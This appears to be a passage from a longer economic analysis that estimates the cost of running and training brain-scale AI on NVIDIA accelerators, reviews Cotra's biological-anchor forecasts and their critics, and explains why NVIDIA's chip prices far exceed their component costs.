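Pricing the hardware by peak FLOP/s alone is the largest mistake. A B200 server costs $75,000 per accelerator, and the middle requirement of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 44% of one accelerator's peak. By that measure, a brain's worth of arithmetic costs $33,000, about 1/1,200 of the $39.6 million that enough memory costs.

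Another error comes from the way NVIDIA advertises speed. Many of its figures are for "sparse" arithmetic, in which two of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them. This doubles the B200's 16-bit speed from 2.25 × 10¹⁵ to 4.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and switching to 4-bit numbers quadruples it again. Comparing one chip's sparse 4-bit speed with another's ordinary ("dense") 16-bit speed can therefore introduce an eightfold error. A brain's connections are also sparse, but they don't follow this fixed pattern, so a brain model won't necessarily run at the higher speed.

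Prices go out of date within months. In December 2025, CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed a server with eight B200s at $68.80 an hour. A year later the company charged $115.04, 67% more, which raised the price of 66 servers from $4,541 to $7,593 an hour. Prices could fall next. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden excess of supply at the end of November, although the index companies that Сизов cites saw little effect on rental prices.

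The price of using an AI model is a poor guide to current hardware prices. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rental prices rose during 2026 while the price of AI-generated text fell, partly because AI companies undercut one another.

Estimates of ownership cost often assume that the hardware is always busy. Data Gravity's GB300 costs $2.56 per useful hour if customers use it 90% of the time and $3.84 if they use it 60% of the time. The 521-accelerator machine costs its owner nearly $14 million a year over four years. If it runs only 2,000 hours a year, about as long as a person works, each hour costs about $6,900, minus a small saving on electricity, compared with $1,582 if it runs constantly. Renting on demand at $9.52 per accelerator-hour would then be cheaper than owning, provided the hardware is available. SemiAnalysis lists H100s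 without a long commitment as sold out from February to April 2026.

A cluster costs more than its chips alone. At $50,000 each, 521 B200s cost $26 million, which is half of the $52.5 million total for buying them, installing them in servers, connecting them and housing them.

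## Pricing a training run based on a human lifetime

A person takes roughly a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn into an adult at peak productivity. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s throughout, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, calls this total the lifetime anchor. It is one of several guesses at the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), roughly AI that could raise world economic growth from 3% a year to 30%.

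In 2026, renting accelerators to do that much arithmetic costs about $1.65 million, less than the price of three B200 servers. Training a model with one parameter for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses would cost about $2 trillion using AI companies' current methods.

### Why training needs a separate estimate

Training requires a total amount of arithmetic, which a buyer can spread over months or years, rather than the particular speed needed to run a brain-equivalent system. Buyers still face a practical deadline because better chips and methods arrive during a slow run. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months uneconomic. Finishing 10²⁴ FLOP in that time requires about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 42 times the brain's assumed speed.

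Training also takes more memory. Running a model takes about two bytes per parameter, but training it commonly takes 16:

- Two bytes hold the parameter.
- Two hold its gradient, which measures how a change in the parameter would affect the model's error.
- Four hold a more precise copy of the parameter, so that rounding doesn't wipe out tiny adjustments.
- Eight hold two running averages of past gradients, which the usual training method needs to set the size of each adjustment.

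At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 10¹⁴ parameters takes 1,600 TB of memory, plus space for the intermediate results of each calculation. Holding the 1,600 TB alone takes 8,334 B200s, compared with 1,042 for the same model at two bytes per parameter. At $75,000 per accelerator, servers with 8,334 B200s would cost $625 million.

### A lifetime of arithmetic on H100s

The price of a training run depends on the total arithmetic, the speed the chips actually reach, and the hourly rent:

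Total: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

One H100 for one hour: 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 1.424 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Accelerator-hours: 10²⁴ ÷ (1.424 × 10¹⁸) = about 702,000

Cost: 702,000 × $2.35 = $1.65 million

The rent is the March 2026 price of a one-year H100 contract. At the $2.74 customers were paying in mid-October, the cost is $1.9 million. The 0.4 is the assumed utilisation, which is half the figure used for running a brain model because it also allows for time lost to memory and communication between chips.

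The assumption of 40% utilisation may be slightly generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula with 15–35% utilisation and $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for the H800, which has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and links. With those ranges, a human lifetime of compute costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. About 975 H100s at 40% utilisation could finish the run in 30 days.

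That price covers one successful run, but developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. If the same shares applied here, compute for the whole project would cost $7–17 million. A team using an unfamiliar learning method might need many more experiments.

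The calculation also assumes that arithmetic is the limit. For ordinary language models this is reasonable, because the training text is available in advance and the chips can apply each parameter to thousands of words at once. A machine that simulates one brain's synapses can't reuse its weights that way. The 521 B200s that hold such a model have enough memory bandwidth to run it at up to 42 times human speed, so a 32-year lifetime would take about nine months:

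10⁹ seconds ÷ 41.7 = 2.4 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 6,660 hours

521 accelerators × 6,660 hours × $5 = $17 million

At the late-November market rent of $9.52, the cost is $33 million. Even these figures are optimistic, because the machine would have to write changed weights back to memory as well as read them, and the links between accelerators probably couldn't carry the spikes that fast. But the cost is still tiny compared with $2 trillion.

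### Twenty tokens for every parameter

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepMind's 2022 experiments with a model called Chinchilla led to a common rule of thumb that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Running a model on one token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 10¹⁴ parameters:

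Tokens: 10¹⁴ × 20 = 2 × 10¹⁵

Total: 6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

One B200 for one hour: 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds = 3.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Accelerator-hours: 1.2 × 10³⁰ ÷ (3.24 × 10¹⁸) = 3.7 × 10¹¹

Cost: 3.7 × 10¹¹ × $5 = $1.85 trillion

The 8,334 B200s that can hold the training data for each parameter would take about 5,000 years to finish the run. Finishing in nine months would take 56 million B200s. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The nine-month run would need about 85 data centres of that size.

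Converting tokens into time makes the two runs easier to compare. Cotra treats the 300 billion tokens used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 as about 100 billion seconds of reading, at three tokens a second.

| | Lifetime anchor | Model with 10¹⁴ parameters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second of experience | 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Seconds of experience | 10⁹ | 6.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Total FLOP | 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10³⁰ |
| Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP | $1.65 | $1.54 |
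| Total cost | $1.65 million | $1.85 trillion |

The two learners do almost the same amount of arithmetic per second of experience, and the chips cost almost the same per FLOP. The model costs about a million times more because it needs 670,000 lifetimes of reading. By comparison, B200 rental prices in late 2026 differ by only a factor of three.

Reading time may be the wrong measure of experience, because people also learn by seeing, hearing and touching. If the senses deliver a million bits a second, a lifetime provides 10¹⁵ bits. At 20 bits per token, which is probably too many, the model's text comes to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, only 40 times as much. However, most of what people see repeats from one second to the next, so they probably learn much less from a bit of visual data than from a bit of text. Nobody knows how to convert between the two, so it's hard to say how much more efficiently people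 learn than models do.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra considered the lifetime anchor too low and gave most weight to estimates based on neural networks. All the estimates are for training a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. The table gives Cotra's median for each estimate and the probability Cotra assigned to it being the right guide. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the largest estimate is too small.

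| Anchor | Median FLOP | Probability | Cost at $5 per B200-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, after adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% | $15 billion |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | $15 trillion |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | $5 quadrillion |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | $46 quadrillion |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | $1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | $1.5 × 10²³ |

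Nobody could pay most of these prices. Cotra forecast that better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would eventually make one of the requirements affordable.

The neural network anchors start with a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of experience, ten times the estimate for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra extrapolated the number of training examples from existing models. The horizon is how much experience the model needs before its performance can be judged. Feedback comes almost immediately when a model predicts the next word, but it might take years when a model is learning to run a company.

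Cotra's short horizon has a median of 32 seconds, the medium one 8.8 hours and the long one about a year. The short-horizon total of 10³¹ FLOP implies about 30 trillion examples of 32 seconds each. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty. A long task may have a short horizon if developers can split it into parts or if skills learned on short tasks carry over to long ones.

The genome anchor assumes a model with brain-sized computation but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The reasoning is that evolution found a compact recipe for growing a brain, and researchers might search for a similarly compact one. Cotra doubted that they could find one quickly. By the same logic, it would have cost only about $2.25 million in 2020 to train a model that learns new video games the way a mouse-sized brain might, but nobody had managed it despite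 various attempts.

The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was like a tiny worm:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This estimate is probably higher than what engineers need, because population sizes depended on food and space, and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. On Cotra's numbers, training DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, used less computation than evolution performed in one second, yet AlphaStar can do far more than the first animals with neurons. However, the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in.

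### The argument over the lifetime anchor

Cotra multiplied the lifetime anchor by 1,000, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", mainly because existing models already needed much more experience than a person. GPT-3 had the equivalent of 100 lifetimes, OpenAI's system for the game Dota had 200, and AlphaStar had 10,000. Another reason is that babies may be born with useful knowledge, such as what a face looks like. Human inventions also tended, in a rough comparison, to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts.

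Cotra's other objection was that several companies could have afforded to train a transformative model if the lifetime anchor were right, but none had done so. AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million to train, and under the lifetime anchor a transformative model would probably have cost $30 million to $1 billion. Cotra therefore ruled out the lowest totals, which raised the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

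Steven Byrnes defended the anchor in 2021. His defence assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm very different from today's neural networks, and that people will eventually find and understand it. If so, the amount of data that neural networks need is weak evidence of how much the new algorithm would need. The market objection would also fail, because companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

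Byrnes also thinks part of the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is already an estimate of what a computer needs to do the brain's work, so there is no reason to add a penalty for human engineering. Byrnes expects that factor to be well below one, because programmers can replace some brain circuits with simpler code. For example, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. On these assumptions, Byrnes gave a better than 25% chance that full training would cost less than $10 million.

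The double-counting argument is convincing, but it doesn't answer the point about babies. The genome has room for little innate knowledge, but even a small amount of information can take a lot of compute to find, and the genome anchor is an estimate of how much. Byrnes answers that researchers would work out the algorithm by thinking, without an automated search. The defence therefore depends on an assumption about scientific progress, and Byrnes acknowledged that the post didn't argue for it.

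Time could also be a problem. AlphaStar's training took 14 days, so Byrnes estimates that ten times as much computation at the same rate would take 140 days, or about 80 times human learning speed. More hardware would shorten this only if the learner can combine lessons from many experiences at once. Some learning has to happen in order (a student needs multiplication before advanced algebra, for example), and Byrnes doesn't know how much of it does.

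### Cotra's revision and the wider objections

In 2022 Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI moved about a decade earlier, to 2040. One reason was that AI that automated most AI research might count as transformative, because it could then speed up everything else. Programming also seemed learnable from short tasks, which made the short-horizon anchor more likely. Cotra had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of almost ten. The Chinchilla results favored a later date, since they implied that a model of a given size should be trained on more data than Cotra had assumed.

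*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attributes most of the remaining error to algorithms. Cotra expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, an estimate based mainly on one study of image classifiers. The actual gain was about 200% a year. Combined with growth in computing, this increased effective training compute 10.7-fold a year, compared with about 3.6-fold under Cotra's assumptions.

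The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the biological comparisons meant little and that some new approach would make them irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach had appeared by early 2026 and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast dates for AI were too late. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two rough guesses, mainly the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. Nostalgebraist mentioned algorithms only briefly.

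Supporters reply that the broad picture doesn't depend on the details. Holden Karnofsky, then of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that AI models would probably soon reach a size comparable to the human brain, and that even some of the most extreme totals might become affordable this century. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't help much in estimating a price, because the medians in the table differ by a factor of ten trillion.

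### What the largest training runs have cost

Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP, or one lifetime at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, long ago. The largest known run in Epoch AI's undated research summary is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. In July 2026 Epoch AI estimated that recent frontier language models took around 10²⁶ FLOP to train, or 100 lifetimes.

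Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Training the Grok 4 AI cost $490 million*. That is $0.98 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that rate, the compute equivalent of a human lifetime would have cost xAI about $1 million. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI relied on xAI's public statements, which were often vague. Epoch AI's emissions figures imply that the run used about 314 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would be $31 million, a small part of the total.

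Costs for 2026 are harder to establish. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data and shows that, as of July 2026, the most expensive known run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Yet Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which would have multiplied them by about 60 over that period. Either the biggest runs have fallen behind the trend, or the data don't include them, which is plausible because Epoch AI has cost estimates for only some models.

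The cost of the final run can also be a poor guide to a developer's total spending. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That would pay for about 6,000 training runs based on a human lifetime, at $1.65 million each, although much of the money presumably went on running models for customers.

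These runs are strong evidence that, with current methods, the amount of compute a brain uses in a lifetime is not enough to train a model to match a human worker. Models trained with at least a hundred times that much are extremely capable, but in November 2026 Epoch AI tested six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the models' training went into learning far more facts and languages than any person knows.

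The runs provide much less evidence about Byrnes's version of the anchor, which is about an algorithm that nobody has used. They do show that hardware costs wouldn't stop a company that found such an algorithm, since even the $33 million estimate for a synapse-by-synapse lifetime is less than a tenth of what Grok 4 cost.

Total FLOP is also an imperfect measure of what a run achieves. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model but wasn't much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, possibly because it lacked other companies' improvements in method. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test whether more compute produces better models.

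Cotra's medians assume 2020 algorithms, so Grok 4's compute has to be adjusted before the two are compared. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years each FLOP achieved as much as 243 did in 2020. On that assumption, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 12 times Cotra's adjusted lifetime median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon median. The lack of 30% economic growth so far is therefore some evidence against the lifetime anchor, even with Cotra's extra factor of 1,000, but not against the neural network anchors.

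## Why an accelerator sells for several times its manufacturing cost

NVIDIA spends about $6,400 on the parts and assembly of one B200 and sells it for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Epoch AI. At $35,000, the middle of that range, the price is about five and a half times the manufacturing cost. Most of the $28,600 difference is profit, with a small part going to research, sales and administration. NVIDIA can earn this much because buyers have few other ways to get enough comparable chips.

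### The parts of a B200

| Part of the module | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), 192 GB | $2,900 | 45% |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 | 17% |
| Parts lost when packaging fails | $1,000 | 16% |
| Two processor chips | $900 | 14% |
| Power parts, circuit board, assembly and testing | $500 | 8% |
| Total | $6,400 | 100% |

The processor chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms to sell. TSMC makes them on round silicon wafers 300 millimetres across, and Epoch AI estimates that a wafer of this type costs $17,000. Each of the B200's two processor chips covers about 800 mm². Dividing the wafer's area by that gives 88 chips, but rectangles fit badly around the edge of a circle, and a standard approximation leaves about 64. Some of those have flaws. If 60% work:

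Working chips per wafer: 64 × 0.6 = 38.4

Cost per working chip: $17,000 ÷ 38.4 = $443

Two chips: $886

Epoch AI assumes that between 40% and 70% of the chips work, which puts the cost of the pair at $760 to $1,330. Even at $1,330, the two chips, which do all the arithmetic, cost less than half as much as the memory beside them.

The memory calculation is simpler. At $15 per gigabyte, 192 GB costs $2,880. Epoch AI's range of $14 to $17 gives $2,690 to $3,260.

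Advanced packaging joins the processor chips and the HBM stacks into one module. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, connects them through tiny pieces of silicon because ordinary circuit boards can't fit enough wires between them. TSMC doesn't publish what it charges NVIDIA for this, so Epoch AI estimates the price from TSMC's revenue. It assumes that CoWoS brings in 70–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue and that NVIDIA uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity. It then raises NVIDIA's share of the revenue by up to 30%, because NVIDIA's packages are large and complicated, and divides the result by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell modules. This is the least direct figure in the table, and an error in the number of modules changes it almost in proportion.

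### How a failed package destroys good memory

By the time TSMC packages a module, the processor chips and memory in it have cost about $3,800. If the finished package fails its test, nobody can take the parts out and use them again. Suppose that 80% of packages pass. NVIDIA then has to buy five sets of parts for every four modules it can sell:

5 × $3,800 ÷ 4 = $4,750 per working module, or $950 more than one set costs

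The packaging charge doesn't need the same adjustment, because Epoch AI already divided TSMC's revenue by the number of good modules. The power parts and circuit board don't need it either, since they are attached after the test.

About three-quarters of the value lost in a failed package is memory. Including that loss raises the memory cost from $2,900 to about $3,600, or 57% of the total. Failures also become more expensive as designers put more memory in each module.

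NVIDIA and its suppliers keep most of these figures private, so Epoch AI gives each uncertain one a range of plausible values. It then calculates the total many times, each time drawing values at random from the ranges. For packaging losses, this gives $420 to $1,700. Using only the middle of the range of pass rates would understate the average loss. Losses add about $2,050 per module at a 65% pass rate and $200 at 95%. If every rate between them is equally likely, the average loss is about $1,010, compared with $950 at the midpoint.

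These uncertainties are too small to account for the difference between price and manufacturing cost. HBM has become more expensive since 2025, so a B200 probably costs more than $6,400 to make now. But even if it cost $8,000, NVIDIA would keep 77% of a $35,000 price.

### Chip margin and company margin

Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after subtracting the cost of production. A module that costs $6,400 to make has a gross margin of 79% at a price of $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) puts the H100's gross margin higher still, at more than 85%.

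NVIDIA's gross margin as a whole is lower than its margin on a module. It reported 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, mainly because it sells most of its Blackwell accelerators inside larger systems, along with parts that probably have lower margins. If each $35,000 module came with $10,000 of other equipment, on which NVIDIA kept half, the gross profit would be $28,600 on the module plus $5,000 on the equipment, or about 75% of the $45,000 sale.

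NVIDIA's accounts show this effect mixed with others. Its gross margin fell from 75.0% to 71.1% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. According to *HBM Is Not an NVIDIA Margin Problem—Yet* (2026), from the investor newsletter streetsignal, NVIDIA attributed the fall mainly to the move to full Blackwell systems and a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips and related purchase commitments. The charge was about 2% of that year's revenue, so it accounts for roughly half of the fall.

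NVIDIA's margin is falling again because of memory costs. The company expects a margin of 71–72% for the quarter ending in January 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Out of its gross margin, NVIDIA has to pay for research, software, customer support, sales and administration, none of which is in the $6,400. It reports most of these costs as operating expenses, which were $9.2 billion in the October quarter on revenue of $115.8 billion. Of every $100 in sales, about $25 went to producing the goods and $8 to operating expenses, leaving $67 in operating profit.

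### Design costs and risk

Design costs explain little of the gap between NVIDIA's prices and its manufacturing costs. Chip companies often cite them to defend high margins, because they have to pay them before they sell anything. If operating expenses, which include design, are the same share of every sale, they come to about $2,800 for a $35,000 module. Adding the manufacturing cost gives $9,200, about a quarter of the price. A year earlier, when revenue was half as large, operating expenses were still only 10% of it, so the result doesn't depend on one exceptional quarter.

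Design costs matter much more to a small competitor. A $1 billion chip design adds about $210 per module when spread over 4.75 million modules, but $20,000 per module when spread over 50,000. A new company could have the same manufacturing cost as NVIDIA and still struggle to sell for less.

NVIDIA also takes a risk by ordering parts years ahead. NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports that its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly for memory. By October they had reached $390 billion, more than three years of production costs at the October quarter's rate, though NVIDIA expects its growth to use them up much sooner. If demand collapsed, NVIDIA could have to pay for parts it couldn't sell. Some of today's profit compensates for that risk, but nobody outside NVIDIA can say how much.

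### Too few chips and too few sellers

In August 2026, NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of sales in the next fiscal year, but that the company expected to have enough supply for growth of only about 70%. NVIDIA expected supply to limit sales until at least the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028. Companies have good reason to tell investors that demand is strong, but rental prices rose too, with CoreWeave charging 67% more for B200 servers in December 2026 than a year before.

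When chips are scarce, a seller can raise the price until some buyers give up. Scarcity explains why some company in the supply chain earns a large profit, but not why that company is NVIDIA rather than TSMC, which gets only $17,000 for a wafer. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) argue in *AI Value Capture* that TSMC could charge much more, because customers want more of its newest capacity than it has. They think TSMC holds back to protect long-term relationships and avoid trouble with regulators. Memory makers have been less restrained, and NVIDIA's falling margin suggests that they are now taking some of the money it used to keep.

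It's hard to separate the effects of scarcity and weak competition on price. Packaging was short in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory has been short since, so there has been no recent period of plentiful supply to show what NVIDIA could charge without a shortage.

NVIDIA's main competitor in selling accelerators to other companies is AMD. In March 2024, Patel and colleagues expected NVIDIA's first Blackwell chip to be far better than AMD's and Intel's current ones, and better than every cloud company's own chip except Google's. Competitors have released new chips since then, but even if the chips are good, they can't expand production quickly because they need the same TSMC factories and memory, and NVIDIA has already reserved much of both. Nishball and colleagues say NVIDIA would gladly pay more for wafers if the higher price shut out competitors.

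### Software and the cost of switching

Programmers write software for NVIDIA's accelerators with a set of tools called CUDA. A company that has built its systems on CUDA has to adapt and retest them before it can use another maker's chips, and the adapted systems may run slowly at first. The delay can cost the company more than it would save by buying cheaper chips.

Software can greatly increase a chip's output. Nishball and colleagues report that a B300, a later Blackwell accelerator, generated about 1,000 tokens per second on one model without three software improvements and about 14,000 with them. A competing chip with equally fast hardware could therefore do far less work if its software were less developed. The test doesn't show how much of NVIDIA's price comes from CUDA, since other companies can make similar improvements for their own chips.

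The largest customers can afford that work. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips as well as on NVIDIA's. Switching is probably harder for smaller companies. Customers other than the largest cloud companies bought $47.5 billion of NVIDIA's data-center products in the October quarter, 44% of the total. NVIDIA told investors that many of these customers have no interest in designing their own chips and want it to supply a complete, working system.

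### What the chip is worth to the buyer

A seller that prices by value starts from what the product earns or saves the buyer. In May 2026, Nishball and colleagues used this idea to estimate what cloud companies could charge for a Rubin accelerator in a Vera Rubin rack. A rent of $4.92 an hour would give the cloud company a return of 15.6% a year, about what it earned on the previous racks, so this is the lowest rent at which the new racks would be worth buying.

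The highest rent comes from comparing Rubin with the GB300. Customers on five-year contracts were paying about $0.70 an hour for each 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic on a GB300. Rubin can do 17.5 times 10¹⁵, so:

17.5 × $0.70 = $12.25 an hour

A customer who pays more than that would do better with a GB300. At a more cautious $0.55, the figure is $9.63, still almost twice the minimum. Nishball and colleagues concluded that NVIDIA could charge about 40% more for its servers and buyers would still get a good improvement in computing per dollar. They suggest NVIDIA kept its prices lower because of competition regulators and because higher prices would push customers towards other chips.

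Their ceiling applies only to customers who need arithmetic. A customer who only needs enough memory for a single brain-sized model has no reason to pay more for a Rubin, since a GB300 has as much.

NVIDIA's prices for products other than GPUs are better evidence of value pricing. Nishball and colleagues surveyed cloud companies and found that one NVIDIA network switch could cost smaller providers twice as much as it cost the largest providers. The smaller companies lack the engineers to design a cheaper network, so they are willing to pay more for one that works immediately. NVIDIA also charged about four times what it paid for the ordinary memory in its GB300 systems, even though other companies design and make that memory.

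Costs still influence the price. A 20% rise in the price of HBM adds $576 to the cost of a B200. By streetsignal's calculation, NVIDIA would have to charge $3,150 more to keep the same percentage margin, because it charges about $5.47 for each dollar of cost. In August, after describing a steep rise in memory prices, NVIDIA announced that it would raise its own prices from early 2027. But it expected a gross margin of 72–73% for the following year, so the increases wouldn't fully restore its earlier 75%. If NVIDIA had already been charging the most that buyers would pay, it would have had little room to pass on its higher costs.

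The prices are also an imperfect measure of what customers can afford on their own. By August 2026 NVIDIA had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI companies, which spend heavily on its hardware. It receives shares in return, so the investments aren't discounts. But NVIDIA expected about a quarter of its sales in the next fiscal year to come from AI companies it was helping to finance, and some of them might buy less without its help.

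### Companies that design their own chips

Google and Amazon avoid NVIDIA's margin on every accelerator they design themselves. If scarcity and weak competition explain most of that margin, the two companies' chips should be much cheaper than NVIDIA's but hard to make in large numbers. The evidence fits this prediction, though neither company publishes what its chips cost.

Both still have to pay the suppliers that NVIDIA pays. TSMC makes and packages their processors, and the only makers of HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon together used 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity by the end of 2025 and nearly all of the world's HBM. Any one of them can get more only if another gets less or the suppliers expand.

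Google also pays design partners, Broadcom and MediaTek, which help turn its TPU designs into chips that TSMC can manufacture and charge a margin for doing so. Amazon owns its chip designer, Annapurna Labs, so it pays those engineers directly. If a cloud company's chip had the same parts as a B200 and a partner kept half of what the cloud company paid, the chip would cost $12,800, a little over a third of NVIDIA's price. That figure excludes what the cloud company spends on its own engineers and software.

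That would be a large saving, yet Amazon is still buying from NVIDIA. In August, its cloud division agreed to install 2 million more NVIDIA GPUs by mid-2028. If each one sells for as much above its manufacturing cost as a B200 does, Amazon will pay about $57 billion more than the GPUs cost to make. It probably wouldn't do that if it could get as many equally useful Trainium chips in time. Google's cloud division is also installing NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks, although Google's TPU was the only in-house chip that Patel and colleagues thought could compete with NVIDIA's chips.

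Companies that design their own chips may still buy NVIDIA's for several reasons. TSMC and the memory makers may not have enough capacity to make more in-house chips, which is how Nishball and colleagues explain the limited supply of TPUs and Trainiums. Cloud customers may also ask for NVIDIA hardware because their programs already run on it. Or each in-house chip may do less work, so the saving per task is smaller than the saving per chip. The purchases alone aren't enough to tell which reason matters most.

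More customers are now trying to design their own chips, as Google and Amazon have. An analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both doing so, and that OpenAI claimed its Jalapeño chip was better than Blackwell. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, replied that many such chips only run finished models in one company's cloud, whereas NVIDIA's can do every stage of AI work anywhere. Huang had an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's existing and planned commitments did include about 12 gigawatts of NVIDIA hardware.

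In-house chips may affect NVIDIA's prices more than its sales. As long as chips are scarce, a large customer will use both its own and NVIDIA's, but each NVIDIA price increase makes the customer's next in-house design easier to justify.

### A component cost is also a price

The $2,900 for HBM is the price NVIDIA pays, which covers the memory maker's wages, factories and profit. If the memory maker had a gross margin of 60%, for example, the memory in a B200 would cost it $1,160 to produce. The $17,000 wafer price also includes TSMC's profit. The packaging figure is a price too, because Epoch AI derived it from TSMC's revenue.

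The cost of a component can therefore rise even when nothing about its manufacturing has changed. Nishball and colleagues report that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026, far more than production costs could have. Most of this increase in NVIDIA's costs is extra margin for the memory makers.

Epoch AI estimated how NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon divided their spending on accelerator components in early 2024 and late 2025:

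| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor chips | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 9% |

The rise in memory's share is probably real. When Epoch AI varied only the cost of memory, the share was 48–56% at the start and 60–67% at the end. These ranges overlap only if it also sets all other component costs at the opposite extreme. Total spending grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the $30 billion increase.

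Memory's share of component cost rose partly because designers put more memory in each accelerator. Excluding packaging losses, memory makes up 54% of a B200's component cost. If its 192 GB were replaced with the B300's 288 GB at the same $15 per gigabyte, and packaging cost 30% more, that share would rise to about 60%. Most of the change in the table could therefore have happened without a higher price per gigabyte.

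This markup matters more for a brain-sized model than for most AI work, because memory capacity determines how many accelerators the model needs. At $15 per gigabyte, the HBM to hold 100 TB costs about $1.5 million. Buying that memory as B200s at $35,000 each costs about $182 per gigabyte, twelve times as much.

### Pricing 521 modules both ways

At manufacturing cost: 521 × $6,400 = $3.3 million

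At selling price: 521 × $35,000 = $18.2 million

A buyer should use the current selling price. At 2026 quotes, the modules account for about $26 million of the complete machine's $52.5 million, and a buyer can't negotiate that down to the $3.3 million they cost to make. Even if NVIDIA gave up its whole margin on the modules, the machine would still cost about $30 million, because the servers, installation and building would cost the same.

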